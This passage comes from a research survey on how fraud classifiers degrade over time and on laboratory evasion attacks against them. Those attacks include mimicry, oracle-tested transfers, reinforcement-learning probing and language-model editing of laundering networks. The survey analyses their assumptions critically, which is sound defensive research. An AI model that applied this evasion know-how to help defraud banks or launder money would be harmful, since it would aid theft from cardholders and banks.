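| October 2013, September 2014 | 0.79 → 0.59 | 0.76 → 0.37 |
| November 2013, August 2014 | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.52 |

The delayed-label classifier's precision fell by half in one stream and nearly doubled in another. Drift can't plausibly have improved a classifier that much, so the rise probably reflects more fraud, or fraud that was easier to catch, in the later month. The same study found a substantial drop in December 2013, which the researchers attributed to cardholders behaving differently before Christmas, though they did not test that explanation.

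### Why reweighting the feedback failed

The standard statistical remedy for the selection bias in investigators' feedback is importance weighting, which gives each training example the weight

w = P(checked) / P(checked | x, y)

so that kinds of payment that investigators rarely check count for more. If the chances of a check are known, the weighted sample resembles the whole stream.

When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this to the feedback classifier, card precision fell from 0.32 to 0.26 in 2014–15 and from 0.32 to 0.25 in 2013–14. Part of the loss may be due to the different random forest implementation they had to use, one that accepts weights. Their main explanation is that payments with a higher estimated probability of fraud are more likely to be checked, so the correction gives less weight to them. A payment with a 90% chance of a check gets a ninetieth of the weight of one with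 a 1% chance, although the riskiest payments are the ones the classifier most needs to rank correctly.

As a control, they also drew the same number of labels at random from payments above €500. That sample is biased too, but selection depends only on the payment amount, and importance weighting worked on it.

Reweighting has another limit, which matters more for new kinds of fraud. It can only change the weight of examples the bank already has, and the bank gets no examples of a fraud that always scores too low to be checked, unless the same card also has a payment that looks suspicious.

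### How long labels really take

Seven days is a reasonable simplification of the delay between the first fraud on a card and the bank blocking it, for cards where somebody eventually noticed the fraud. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured this delay in a working fraud detection system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. The bank blocked only about 1% of defrauded cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

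Other sources give much longer delays. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* puts the usual wait for labels at one to six months. Solozobov writes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. The figures partly measure different things. A bank can block a card as soon as it confirms one fraud, but it can't count the rest of that month's payments as genuine until customers have had time to complain. Fraud with a synthetic identity may never be labeled, because there is no victim to complain.

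Payments made after a fraud can help detect it, because thieves keep using the card. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, about 78% of defrauded cards had at least two more transactions within a day of the first fraud. Using 30 million transactions from January to April 2017, they trained neural networks that read a card's payments as a sequence. A network given the payment in question and the four before it had an area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates, of 0.336. Replacing two of the earlier payments with two later ones raised it to 0.381. For the first fraud on each card, the same change raised it from 0.137 to 0.218.

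A method that waits for later payments can't stop the payment being scored, but it could help a bank block the card sooner than it does now. The method also depends on fraudsters using a card repeatedly in a short time. The researchers mention an expert intuition that fraudsters do this to get the most out of a card, but the method would find little if a fraudster took only one payment a month.

### A fraud that ends before its labels arrive

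The number of frauds can jump and fall back within weeks. *SR-Fraud* (2026) evaluates a language-model fraud detector on nine weeks of a production payment stream. The sample includes all the fraud confirmed in that period. Eight of the weeks had between 38 and 103 frauds each, and the other had 235. The weeks on either side of that burst averaged about 97, so it added roughly 140 frauds.

Suppose all 140 came from one new method that fraudsters used 20 times a day for seven days and then dropped. Consider the delayed-label classifier from the replay above, which retrains nightly on labels that arrive seven days late.

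- **Days 1 to 7.** Thieves use the new method. The classifier has no delayed labels for it, and catches it only as far as it resembles older fraud.
- **Day 8.** The labels for day 1 arrive and enter that night's training.
- **Day 9.** A classifier that has learned from the new method scores payments for the first time, two days after the last such fraud.
- **Days 9 to 22.** The training window covers eight days, so the abandoned method stays in it for two weeks. During this time the classifier may raise false alarms on genuine payments that look similar.

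In general, if a method lasts L days at a steady rate and labels take δ days, the share of its frauds that face a classifier trained on the method's own delayed labels is

max(0, (L − δ − 1) / L)

If a fraud method lasts 30 days, the classifier in use has trained on it for 73% of that time with a seven-day delay, and for none of it with a 30-day delay. Retraining less often than nightly lowers the 73% figure. At a company that takes several months to release a new version, as Fang and colleagues describe at Visa, fraudsters could use a method for a whole season before the company deployed a classifier trained on it.

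Feedback can shorten the wait for labels, but only if somebody notices the new fraud early. If the bank blocks 30% of the affected cards within a day, it has labels for about six of the first day's 20 frauds by the end of day 2. The feedback classifier learns from only about 1,500 checked cards, while the delayed-label classifier's eight days of data contain around 1.5 million payments. Six frauds are a much larger share of the smaller set, which is another reason to train the two classifiers separately.

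A generative model could shorten L by making new methods easier to invent and test. These streams contain no evidence that this has happened, but the formula implies that faster turnover would hurt a classifier even if each new method were no better disguised than the last.

### When the features shift and performance doesn't

Data can change without making a classifier worse. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) screened five real datasets for ones where change over time made a deployed model worse. One candidate was the IEEE-CIS fraud data, a public collection of about 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Dasari split it at its midpoint, compared each feature's distribution in the two halves, and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted. But performance either did not fall or fell only at some points in time, so Dasari rejected the dataset.

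The count of 190 shifted features gives almost no information about the size of the shifts. Dasari used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and counted a feature as shifted at p < 0.001. With about 295,000 payments in each half, a gap of about 0.005 is enough to meet that threshold, so the test can detect changes far too small to affect a classifier. The shifts are still real, because chance alone would produce fewer than one such result among 428 features.

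Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained models on the earliest 60% of the same data and split the rest into four consecutive windows. The feature that had changed most in each window showed a large gap, between 0.157 and 0.225, but a supervised random forest showed no significant loss in any window.

Ozechi concludes that P(y|x) was stable, partly because knowing which payments were fraudulent did not make it easier to tell a later window from the training period. But this test could easily miss a moderate change in fraud. Under 5% of the payments were fraudulent, so even a complete change in fraud could have improved that classification by only a few percentage points. Changes in fraud barely move P(x) for the same reason. The forest's steady performance is stronger evidence that P(y|x) was stable.

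An unsupervised detector did get worse. Ozechi also trained an isolation forest, which ignores labels and flags payments that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Over the same period the share of fraudulent payments fell from 4.32% to 3.75%, which lowers F1 by itself. In terms of the fraud rate π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f,

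F1 = 2πd / (πd + (1 − π)f + π)

Suppose d and f stayed at values that give an F1 of 0.27 in the first window. If precision and the detection rate were both 0.27 in that window, the lower fraud rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.255. It could not reduce F1 below 0.24 whatever the starting values, so rarer fraud explains at most about two-fifths of the fall. It explains even less of the drop in the area under the precision-recall curve. That area fell by 46%, and the change in the fraud rate could have caused a fall of at most 14%. The scores also kept falling between the third and fourth windows, even though the fraud rate rose from 3.13% to 3.75%.

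The isolation forest did get worse, and the more likely reason is that later fraud stood out less from ordinary payments. The model's age was probably not the cause, because Ozechi trained four more isolation forests, one on each later window, and all of them, including the one trained on the last window, also did worse on the last window than on the first. Successful mimicry would produce this pattern, but the dataset comes from a 2019 competition, before criminals had capable language models, so something other than those models must have caused it.

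The loss is much bigger on a different kind of dataset. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tests a random forest that combines each transaction's attributes with features of the surrounding network. Average precision was 0.925 on validation data and 0.537 in a later test period. Illicit transactions also became rarer, which would lower average precision by itself, but AUC, which doesn't depend on how common they are, fell too, from 0.977 to 0.853. The chance that the model ranks a random illicit transaction below a random legitimate one thus rose from 2.3% to 14.7%. Classifiers evidently go stale much faster on some real streams than on others.

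### When to retrain

Dasari's main experiment compares ways of deciding when to retrain a linear classifier. It uses no fraud data, only synthetic data, network traffic with intrusions, and Lending Club loans. Dasari added artificial drift to the two real datasets. The classifier could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new version took time to train and deploy. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule. Another retrained whenever the recent error rate passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, an algorithm that looks for a statistically significant change in the error rate.

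When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, the fixed schedule had the best average accuracy after the drift on every dataset.

| Accuracy after drift | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The policies that retrained only after detecting a problem mostly wasted their retraining budgets. On the synthetic data, the error threshold reacted to random noise and used about two-thirds or more of its retrainings before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely, because a gradual rise in errors was seldom abrupt enough to trigger it. The error threshold did slightly better than the schedule only when the drift switched back and forth between two states, and that difference was not statistically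 significant.

No policy could start a retraining while another was in progress, so the fixed schedule lost half its retrainings when deployment took longer than the scheduled interval. But under abrupt drift, slow deployment raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delay stopped the policy from using its whole budget on noise.

When the classifier also made a small update after every case, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin in any of 54 comparisons.

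That last result is the least likely to carry over to fraud, because Dasari assumed that every label arrives immediately after the prediction. A bank could make small updates only from alerts, which are a biased sample, or from labels that are already weeks old. Delay would also hurt the two policies that depend on the error rate, since the bank wouldn't know it yet. A fixed schedule needs labels for retraining but not for deciding when to retrain, so its advantage may be larger in fraud detection, although Dasari didn't test this.

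While screening the IEEE-CIS data, Dasari found that ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations, because errors on such unbalanced data fluctuate so much.

Production systems sometimes retrain in response to errors. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system built on language models that retrains when the seven-day average of its main performance measure falls 5% below the level where it settled after the last update. During a 90-day period, one such drop triggered retraining on day 32, and performance then climbed for about a week. The paper attributes the recovery to new cases that experts had labelled. That is plausible, but no copy of the old model ran alongside the new one, so some of the recovery could have come from a change in the cases themselves.

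### Datasets made by generative models

Banks rarely release real transactions, so researchers often use substitutes. The Bank Account Fraud datasets, which Jesus and colleagues released in 2022, are popular for studying fraudulent account applications. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains that they were made by passing an anonymised real dataset through a generative adversarial network with added privacy protection. The data change over time and contain very few frauds, which makes them useful for comparing methods under drift.

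Synthetic datasets are weaker evidence about how fraud changes, because any pattern in them has been reproduced by a generator. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) benchmarks how well generators of tabular data reproduce the timing and frequency of transactions and the links between accounts, and reports that they do it badly. It also notes that the original papers on several widely used generators never checked these properties. The problem may vary between generators, and it may matter less for account applications, which contain less of this kind of history than a stream of card payments. Still, when a classifier stays accurate on generated records, the generator may have left out the parts of fraud that change most.

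### Why the records don't reveal the cause

A classifier's performance can decline in the same way whether fraudsters are adapting to it or customers are shopping for Christmas. Tax and colleagues write that companies retrain fraud models unusually often because of "adversarial drift". People who run these systems may well be right about that, but frequent retraining would also make sense if fraud changed only because of new merchants, new payment methods and new supplies of stolen cards.

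Replays are particularly unsuited to showing whether fraudsters adapt to a classifier. Thieves in 2014 faced the bank's live system and got no feedback from the static classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues later ran over their payments. Its losses therefore reflect only general change and whatever thieves did to evade the live system that also fooled the static one. A replay might understate how fast a deployed classifier decays when people are probing it. In live systems such as *SHERLOCK*, fraudsters can respond to the model, but a falling score doesn't show whether they did.

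The large card streams end in 2015 and 2017, and the IEEE-CIS data were public by 2019, so all of them predate capable language models. This makes them a useful baseline for measuring later changes in classifier performance. The newer production studies don't record which frauds involved generated text, voices or documents, so even a clear decline in performance couldn't be attributed to generative models.

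Banks may already hold better data. Solozobov writes that large payment processors routinely run candidate models alongside the live one before promoting them. A bank that kept one of these shadow models unchanged through a period of decline could test for targeted evasion by comparing the shadow model's losses with the live model's. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

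## Laboratory attacks on fraud classifiers

Researchers can rarely tell from recorded payments whether fraudsters were targeting a particular classifier. They can instead simulate attacks on a classifier they control and count the frauds that get past it. They have to decide what the simulated fraudster knows, which parts of a payment the fraudster can alter, and how many failed attempts the bank will tolerate. These assumptions often affect the results more than the attack method does.

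### How payments differ from images

Most attack methods come from image recognition, where an attacker can send a model thousands of slightly altered copies of a picture, see how it classifies each one, and use the best. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a card thief can't practise this way, because every query is also an attack. If an attempt fails, the bank may block the card, so the thief has to balance learning from unfamiliar payments against earning from ones that already work. Timing is also a problem. An earlier survey by Lunghi and colleagues describes research that compares attacks on live data streams to the "secretary problem", in which an employer must accept or reject each job candidate before meeting the next.

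The thief also can't see or directly set the aggregated features. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains that a standard attack algorithm may therefore generate a record that no real payment could produce, such as one showing no payments on a card in the past day but €300 of spending in the same period.

Thieves have an advantage over people who attack image classifiers, because an altered image has to look normal to people, while bank staff never see most payments. A strange payment with a low fraud score will get past the bank, although the cardholder may notice it later and report it. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that employees review the data, and its attacks avoid the fields they usually check. That assumption fits loan applications, the paper's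 main example, better than card payments.

### What the attacker knows

*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already shown, with data from a large Italian bank, that mimicry could hide fraud from a detection system. The 2020 study examined how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the system. It used about a million genuine online banking transactions from 2012 to 2015. The bank's data had no frauds left in it, so the researchers and banking experts created synthetic ones.

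The imagined attacker has broken into a customer's online bank account with malware or a phishing message and can read a month of past transactions. The attacker chooses the amount and time of each transfer and sends the money to an account the customer has never paid before. The attacker first tests each transfer on an "oracle", a stand-in fraud classifier trained on whatever data the attacker could get, and sends only those the oracle classifies as legitimate.

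The table gives results for the least informed attacker, whose oracle was trained on older data and used different features than the bank's classifier did. The attacker tried to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts.

| Bank's detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Attacked accounts with at least one transfer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% |
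| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 6% | 80% | 69% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| BankSealer | 88% | 95% | 6% |

BankSealer, the system in use at the partner bank, missed 95% of the frauds in the attack, but it also missed 88% of the ordinary frauds in the test. The researchers couldn't tune it to their data as they did the other detectors. The attack made far more difference to the random forest, which normally missed 4% of frauds.

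Evasion rates per transfer also overstate what the attacker can steal. The oracle rejected 41.5% of the planned transfers, so the attacker never sent them. Of the transfers sent, 63% got past the random forest, and these should have been worth about €1.5 million. Carminati and colleagues report a loss of only €650,507, apparently because they stop counting transfers from an account once the bank catches one.

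More knowledge hardly helped the attacker unless it included an exact copy of the classifier. When the attacker had the bank's own training data, 57% of its transfers got past the random forest, a slightly lower share than before. An attacker with an exact copy evaded the classifier every time, but that is true almost by definition, because such an attacker sends only transfers that the copy has already passed.

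In all four versions of the attack, though, the criminal has the victim's recent history, which may be the most valuable knowledge. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues object that infecting every victim's device is much harder than buying stolen card numbers, which limits how far such attacks can spread. They add that many classifiers also use the merchant's history, which malware on a customer's phone can't reveal.

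### What the attacker can change

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on a public Kaggle dataset of European card payments from 2013. Their attacker knew the model's exact weights and moved every feature of each detected fraud by 2.2 in whichever direction made the payment look more genuine. This lowered the detection rate from 92% to 56%.

Of the 30 features, 28 are anonymised, uncorrelated combinations of the original features, produced by principal component analysis (PCA). One successful attack changed the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by 2.2 seconds, which any thief could do, but it also moved all 28 anonymised features by 2.2. Nobody knows what kind of payment would have those values, or whether such a payment could exist.

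The detection rate stayed at 56% however much further the attacker moved the features. Fok and colleagues interpret this as a limit on the attack's effectiveness, but a logistic regression shouldn't have one. It adds up weighted features, so moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction lowers the total by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

where wᵢ are the weights. A large enough ε should make any fraud pass. The likely explanation is numerical. The method finds its direction from a gradient that contains the factor p − 1, where p is the model's probability of fraud. For the most obvious frauds, the computer may round p to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero and the method leaves those payments unchanged.

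Of the 36 altered frauds that got past the logistic regression, 34 also got past a random forest, a transfer rate of 94%. But the attack had started with about 90 detected frauds, so fewer than two in five of those got past both models.

High transfer rates matter for banks that want to compare a live classifier with a second one that gives fraudsters no feedback. If both are trained on the same payments and features, as these two were, an attack on one could make both perform worse, and the bank could mistake the attack for a general change in fraud. A second classifier trained on different data and features would be a better control.

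An attacker who can't edit a customer's transaction history may still be able to add to it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) tests models that read a customer's transactions in sequence, each recorded as a merchant code and an amount. Adding a couple of generated transactions was enough to fool a deep-learning model. Adding transactions is closer to what a fraudster with account access can do than altering anonymised features is, although each extra payment costs money and gives the bank another chance to notice the attack.

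*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these assumptions about control matter by attacking the same neural networks under different rules and reporting the area under the precision-recall curve. The unrestricted attack could change any feature by up to 0.1 on a standardised scale. A second version repaired some invalid values after each step, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A third also froze the fields that a real attacker couldn't reach.

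| Dataset | No attack | Unrestricted | With repairs | With repairs and frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

On the IEEE-CIS payments, the unrestricted attack reduced the classifier's performance by 83%, but the most restricted one reduced it by only 5%. In the unrestricted attack, none of the records that changed the classifier's decision were valid. The results for loans differed because borrowers report much of the information themselves, including their income and the loan's purpose, and the classifier relied on those fields.

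The 5% figure is probably too low. A limit of 0.1 is about a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical feature, and a thief can change an amount by much more than that. The limit also stops the attack from switching categories, which requires changing one field from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. Limits of this kind come from image research, where small changes are hard to see, but thieves don't need to keep their changes small.

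### Learning from blocked payments

FRAUD-RLA more closely matches the situation of someone with many stolen cards. The attack needs no training data, victim history or copy of the classifier, and learns only from whether each payment passes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats more often those that earn a reward.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues divide a payment's features into those the attacker chooses, those the attacker knows but can't change, and those the attacker can't see. A small neural network takes the known features as input and produces a probability distribution over the ones the attacker controls. The attack program draws values for those features from the distribution and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the system blocks it, then adjusts the network to make successful choices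 more likely. Each attempt uses a new payment with its own hidden features.

The researchers attacked a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. In the main experiment, a simulator generated customers who shopped at different payment terminals, with frauds added according to fixed patterns. Both classifiers detected a little over 80% of fraud in ordinary tests. For comparison, the researchers tried mimicry, which fitted simple statistical distributions to genuine payments and used those distributions to generate the features an attacker could control.

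The table shows the share of all attempts that had passed so far.

| Features the attacker controls | Forest, 300 attempts | Forest, 1,000 | Forest, 4,000 | Forest, best mimicry | Neural network, 4,000 | Neural network, best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| All except terminal history | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All except card history | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
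| Only the payment's own details | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

These rates are cumulative, so they obscure how often attempts failed while the attack was still learning. Against the random forest, when the attacker could control every feature, only 45 of the first 300 payments passed. After 1,000 attempts, 370 had passed and 630 had failed. After 4,000, 3,000 had passed and 1,000 had failed. About 88% of the last 3,000 attempts passed, but a thief who lost a card with each failure would have lost 630 cards in the first 1,000 attempts.

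Mimicry needed no such learning period and got 86% of payments past the same forest, so an attacker making 300 attempts would have lost about 42 cards instead of 255. It needed genuine payments to copy, but 1,000 worked nearly as well as the whole training set. For an attacker who could control every feature, a small leaked dataset would therefore have been more useful than thousands of attempts.

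No real attacker has that much control, because it would mean setting the card's past spending and the terminal's past fraud. In the most realistic case, the last row of the table, FRAUD-RLA got only 28% of payments past the random forest after 4,000 attempts, barely more than mimicry did. The forest missed about 18% of fraud even without an attack, so the attack added perhaps ten percentage points.

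The neural network had almost the same detection rate as the other classifier in ordinary tests, but it let through 97% of the attack payments even when the attacker controlled only the payment's own details and the history was hidden. FRAUD-RLA succeeded more often under these limits than when it controlled every feature, perhaps because each extra feature is another value the learner can get wrong. A bank that compared the two classifiers only on past fraud would not have seen this difference.

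It's less clear that tree-based classifiers are safer in general. Carminati and colleagues also found the random forest harder to evade than the neural network. But when Zeng and colleagues ran an unrestricted attack on the IEEE-CIS data without using the model's internals, XGBoost's area under the curve was 0.037, compared with 0.109 for the neural network. On the Kaggle payments, XGBoost's area was 0.774 under the same attack but 0.002 under another that used only the classifier's decisions.

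### Would FRAUD-RLA work against a bank?

The 97% figure may be a poor measure of profit. FRAUD-RLA earns the same reward for a €5 payment as for a €500 one, so it can succeed by learning to make payments too small to matter. Carminati and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the amounts and counting the money stolen.

One feature of the experiment probably made the attack look weaker than it would be in practice. The researchers balanced the data, giving the classifiers far more fraud than a bank would see. If half the payments were fraudulent, the random forest's precision of 0.95 and detection rate of 0.82 imply a false-positive rate of

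0.82 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 4.3%

That is one genuine payment in 23. The European retail bank described earlier raised false alarms on roughly one in 3,700. A bank would have to raise its threshold considerably to get near that rate, and it would then miss more fraud, which would make the attacker's task easier.

Most of the other simplifications favour the attacker. The classifier never changed during the 4,000 attempts, whereas a bank can retrain on confirmed frauds. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues suggest that a fast attack could finish before the bank adapts, but it would be hard to hide. A stream of 180,000 payments a day with 0.2% fraud contains about 360 frauds, so adding 4,000 attempts in one day would raise fraud to about 12 times its usual level. At 20 attempts a day, the attack would take 200 days, during which a bank could retrain the classifier every night.

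A card network might be more exposed than a single bank because a gang could spread its attempts across many banks while still learning about one shared score. Visa's release cycles also last for months.

In the experiment, failed attempts also had no lasting effect. At a real bank, a series of blocked payments would raise the fraud rate of the merchants involved, and investigators would check the cards' other transactions. The thief would also get less clear feedback. A payment can fail because the card has reached its limit or the cardholder has reported it stolen, and if the classifier runs after authorisation, the thief may learn about an alert only when the next payment fails.

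FRAUD-RLA did much better against random forests on the Kaggle payments. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and couldn't see the rest, 64% of 4,000 attempts passed, compared with 34% for mimicry. But the features were anonymised, so the researchers had to assign them to these groups at random, and a feature the attacker controlled might include part of the cardholder's spending history. The features in the simulated data kept their meanings, so the 28% is a better guide to the effect of hidden histories, although the simulated customers and fraudsters are much simpler than real ones.

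### Editing money-laundering networks

Launderers need to disguise a whole chain of transfers, so they have more to change than someone making a single card payment. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark of about three million transactions between 50,000 people and businesses. An automated editor made the laundering harder to detect by adding, merging or splitting accounts and changing the amounts and times of transfers. It learned to make changes that lowered a detector's score.

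Detection was much worse on TransXion than on older benchmarks. XGBoost had an average precision of 0.17, compared with 0.38 on AMLWorld and 0.92 on AMLSim. These figures don't isolate the effect of the editing, because the datasets differ in many ways and average precision depends on how common laundering is. LightGBM, a similar algorithm, had an AUC of 0.41 on TransXion, which is worse than chance. But the researchers had probably set it up badly, because its AUC on AMLSim was only 0.49, compared with 0.99 for XGBoost.

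A second experiment is more informative because it kept the AMLWorld network fixed and changed only the laundering. The first detector in the table is a graph neural network, which combines information from connected accounts.

| Version of AMLWorld | Graph network, average precision | Graph network, AUC | XGBoost, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.986 | 0.376 |
| Edited by a language model without training on a detector's scores | 0.538 | 0.984 | 0.401 |
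| Edited after training on a detector's scores | 0.512 | 0.980 | 0.328 |
| Edited using scores from a tree-based detector | 0.430 | 0.974 | not given |

When the editor had trained on a detector's scores, its edits lowered average precision by 20% for the graph network and 13% for XGBoost. Without that training, its edits made laundering easier for XGBoost to find. This suggests that feedback from a detector makes the edits more effective, and that merely making laundering look different may not help the launderer.

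The largest loss for the graph network, 33%, came from edits guided by a different type of detector. This fits the transfer results from card fraud, but it is odd that these edits hurt the graph network more than the standard edits did. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the figures include no measure of variation between runs.

AUC barely moved in any version, but average precision is the better guide here, since investigators review only the top of the ranking.

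The detectors seem to have been trained as well as tested on edited laundering. If so, the experiment shows that the edited laundering was harder to learn, but not how many transfers a classifier trained before the launderers changed their methods would miss. The editor also received numerical scores and could revise its work repeatedly, whereas a real launderer would normally learn only that a bank had frozen an account or asked questions. The detectors were also at a disadvantage because they were given only the transactions. Banks also collect customer profiles, and adding these raised average precision on TransXion for the tree-based models and all four graph networks tested.

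### How realistic the studies are

The attackers in these studies have quite different advantages.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | What the attacker may try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | The victim's last month of transactions, and data for training an oracle | Amount and time | One attempt per transfer, after testing on the oracle |
| Cartella and colleagues | The training data, and which fields staff probably check | 16 of 20 loan-application fields | Repeated queries to the model |
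| Fok and colleagues | The exact logistic regression | All 30 features | One altered version of each fraud |
| Zeng and colleagues, main attack | The exact neural network | All fields, or only those an attacker could reach | Ten small steps per record |
| Lunghi and colleagues | At most, some fixed features | All features, or only some of them | Up to 4,000 attempts, with every failure counted |
| Chen and colleagues | A detector's score for each set of edits | Accounts, amounts and times | Repeated edits within a fixed budget |

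Unrealistic assumptions are common in research on attacks against models that use tabular data (data in rows and columns). *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers that proposed new attacks, five of them about finance. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded, and 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible. But only 13 dealt with all three main constraints: fields the attacker can't change, limits on the values a field can take, and relationships between fields.

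Far fewer papers ran other tests. Fifteen checked whether an attack on one model also worked on another, and 19 tested an attack against a defence. Eleven considered whether the altered records would look plausible. Thirty considered whether their datasets suited the threat they were studying, and 12 used just one dataset.

Eighteen papers looked at efficiency, mostly by measuring computing time. Dyrmishi and colleagues name four that counted queries, the measure that matters most when each failed attempt can lose the attacker a card. They found one paper that measured success by how much money the bank lost.

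The review may make research on payment fraud look slightly worse than it is, because it excluded attacks that start from raw data, before the system calculates its features. Carminati and colleagues' attack starts there, as any real payment must. The review's criteria also don't cover whether the target retrains or whether investigators respond, so it doesn't count how many studies ignore retraining and investigators' responses.

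Cartella and colleagues had to adapt three standard image attacks before they worked on a fraud classifier, which they tested with 1,000 German loan applications. The attacks initially failed every time because they stopped once the predicted probability of fraud fell below 0.5, while the lender's threshold was 0.192. After the researchers corrected this, all three attacks succeeded every time, but up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic. Further changes removed the unrealistic values and kept the attacks from altering four fields that an applicant couldn't change, and the success rate remained 100%.

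The researchers then tried the method on a fraud detection system in commercial use, which they couldn't name for security reasons. They built their own model of the system, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%. The researchers expected a higher rate if they aimed for lower scores on their own model before submitting transactions.

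## Experiments with generated transactions and language-model fraudsters

Most laboratory attacks try to disguise one fraud at a time. A generative model could instead learn from many examples to disguise any fraud, or it could generate a whole spending history from scratch. Researchers have tried both, and others have had language models play the fraudster in conversations with banks and victims. Few of these experiments include a classifier that scores payments, which limits what they can show about how these classifiers degrade.

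### Generators trained to attack

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, turned four generators of tabular data into attackers. An ordinary generator starts from random numbers and produces a new record. The attacking version starts from a real record x and produces an altered one, x + δ. Its training minimises a loss with three parts:

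L = L_real − α · L_fool + β · L_change

L_real is the generator's usual loss, which is low when the output resembles the training data. L_fool is the target classifier's loss on the altered record, and subtracting it trains the generator to cause mistakes. L_change is the size of the alteration δ, so larger alterations increase the total loss. The weights α and β set the trade-off between the three terms.

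This loss does not rule out impossible records, such as one where a card's average payment is larger than its largest payment, so the researchers added a repair layer. The layer takes a list of rules, written mostly as linear inequalities. If a record breaks a rule, the layer makes the smallest change that satisfies all of them. For example, if a record has an average payment of €120 and a largest payment of €100, the layer could lower the average to €100. The generator can train with the layer in place or use it only afterwards.

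The researchers attacked three neural networks on four datasets, which cover web addresses used for phishing, intensive-care patients, home-equity borrowers and faulty steel plates, but not card payments. An attack succeeded if the altered record obeyed the rules, stayed close to the original and made the network give a wrong answer. The table shows the results against one network for the most successful type of generator, a generative adversarial network called WGAN.

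| Share of records that the network got wrong | Web addresses | Patients | Borrowers | Steel plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 9% | 22% | 28% | 35% |
| WGAN without repair | 59% | 4% | 33% | 25% |
| WGAN with repair, better version | 60% | 22% | 95% | 54% |
| Genetic search | 85% | 64% | 100% | 74% |

The 95% success rate on borrowers was the highest of any generator in the study. Much of that success came from the repair layer, since the same generator reached only 33% without it. On the patient data, no generator's success rate exceeded the network's ordinary error rate. The other three types of generator had isolated successes, such as 60% for one of them on the borrowers, but only WGAN worked with any consistency.

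The last row of the table shows MOEVA, a genetic search that alters a record in many ways, keeps the most promising versions and alters those again. It beat the generators in all 12 combinations of dataset and network, and it was the best attack, or tied for best, in nine of them.

Generators are faster than the search. The WGAN versions trained in under 25 minutes and then produced altered records in a fraction of a second. But training requires the classifier itself or a good copy, and a fraudster with a copy can run the slower search on it as often as they like. Speed is probably more useful to a bank that wants thousands of attacks to train its own classifier than to a thief with a few hundred stolen cards.

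*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) is a later attempt to alter records while keeping them within the distribution of real data. The closest later work on transactions is the money-laundering editor of Chen and colleagues, which learned from a detector's scores. To keep the edits realistic, they rejected unrealistic ones instead of repairing them. An edited group of launderers entered the simulated network only if every member matched an account with a suitable profile and the transfers could happen in the right order.

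### Whether generated behaviour looks real over time

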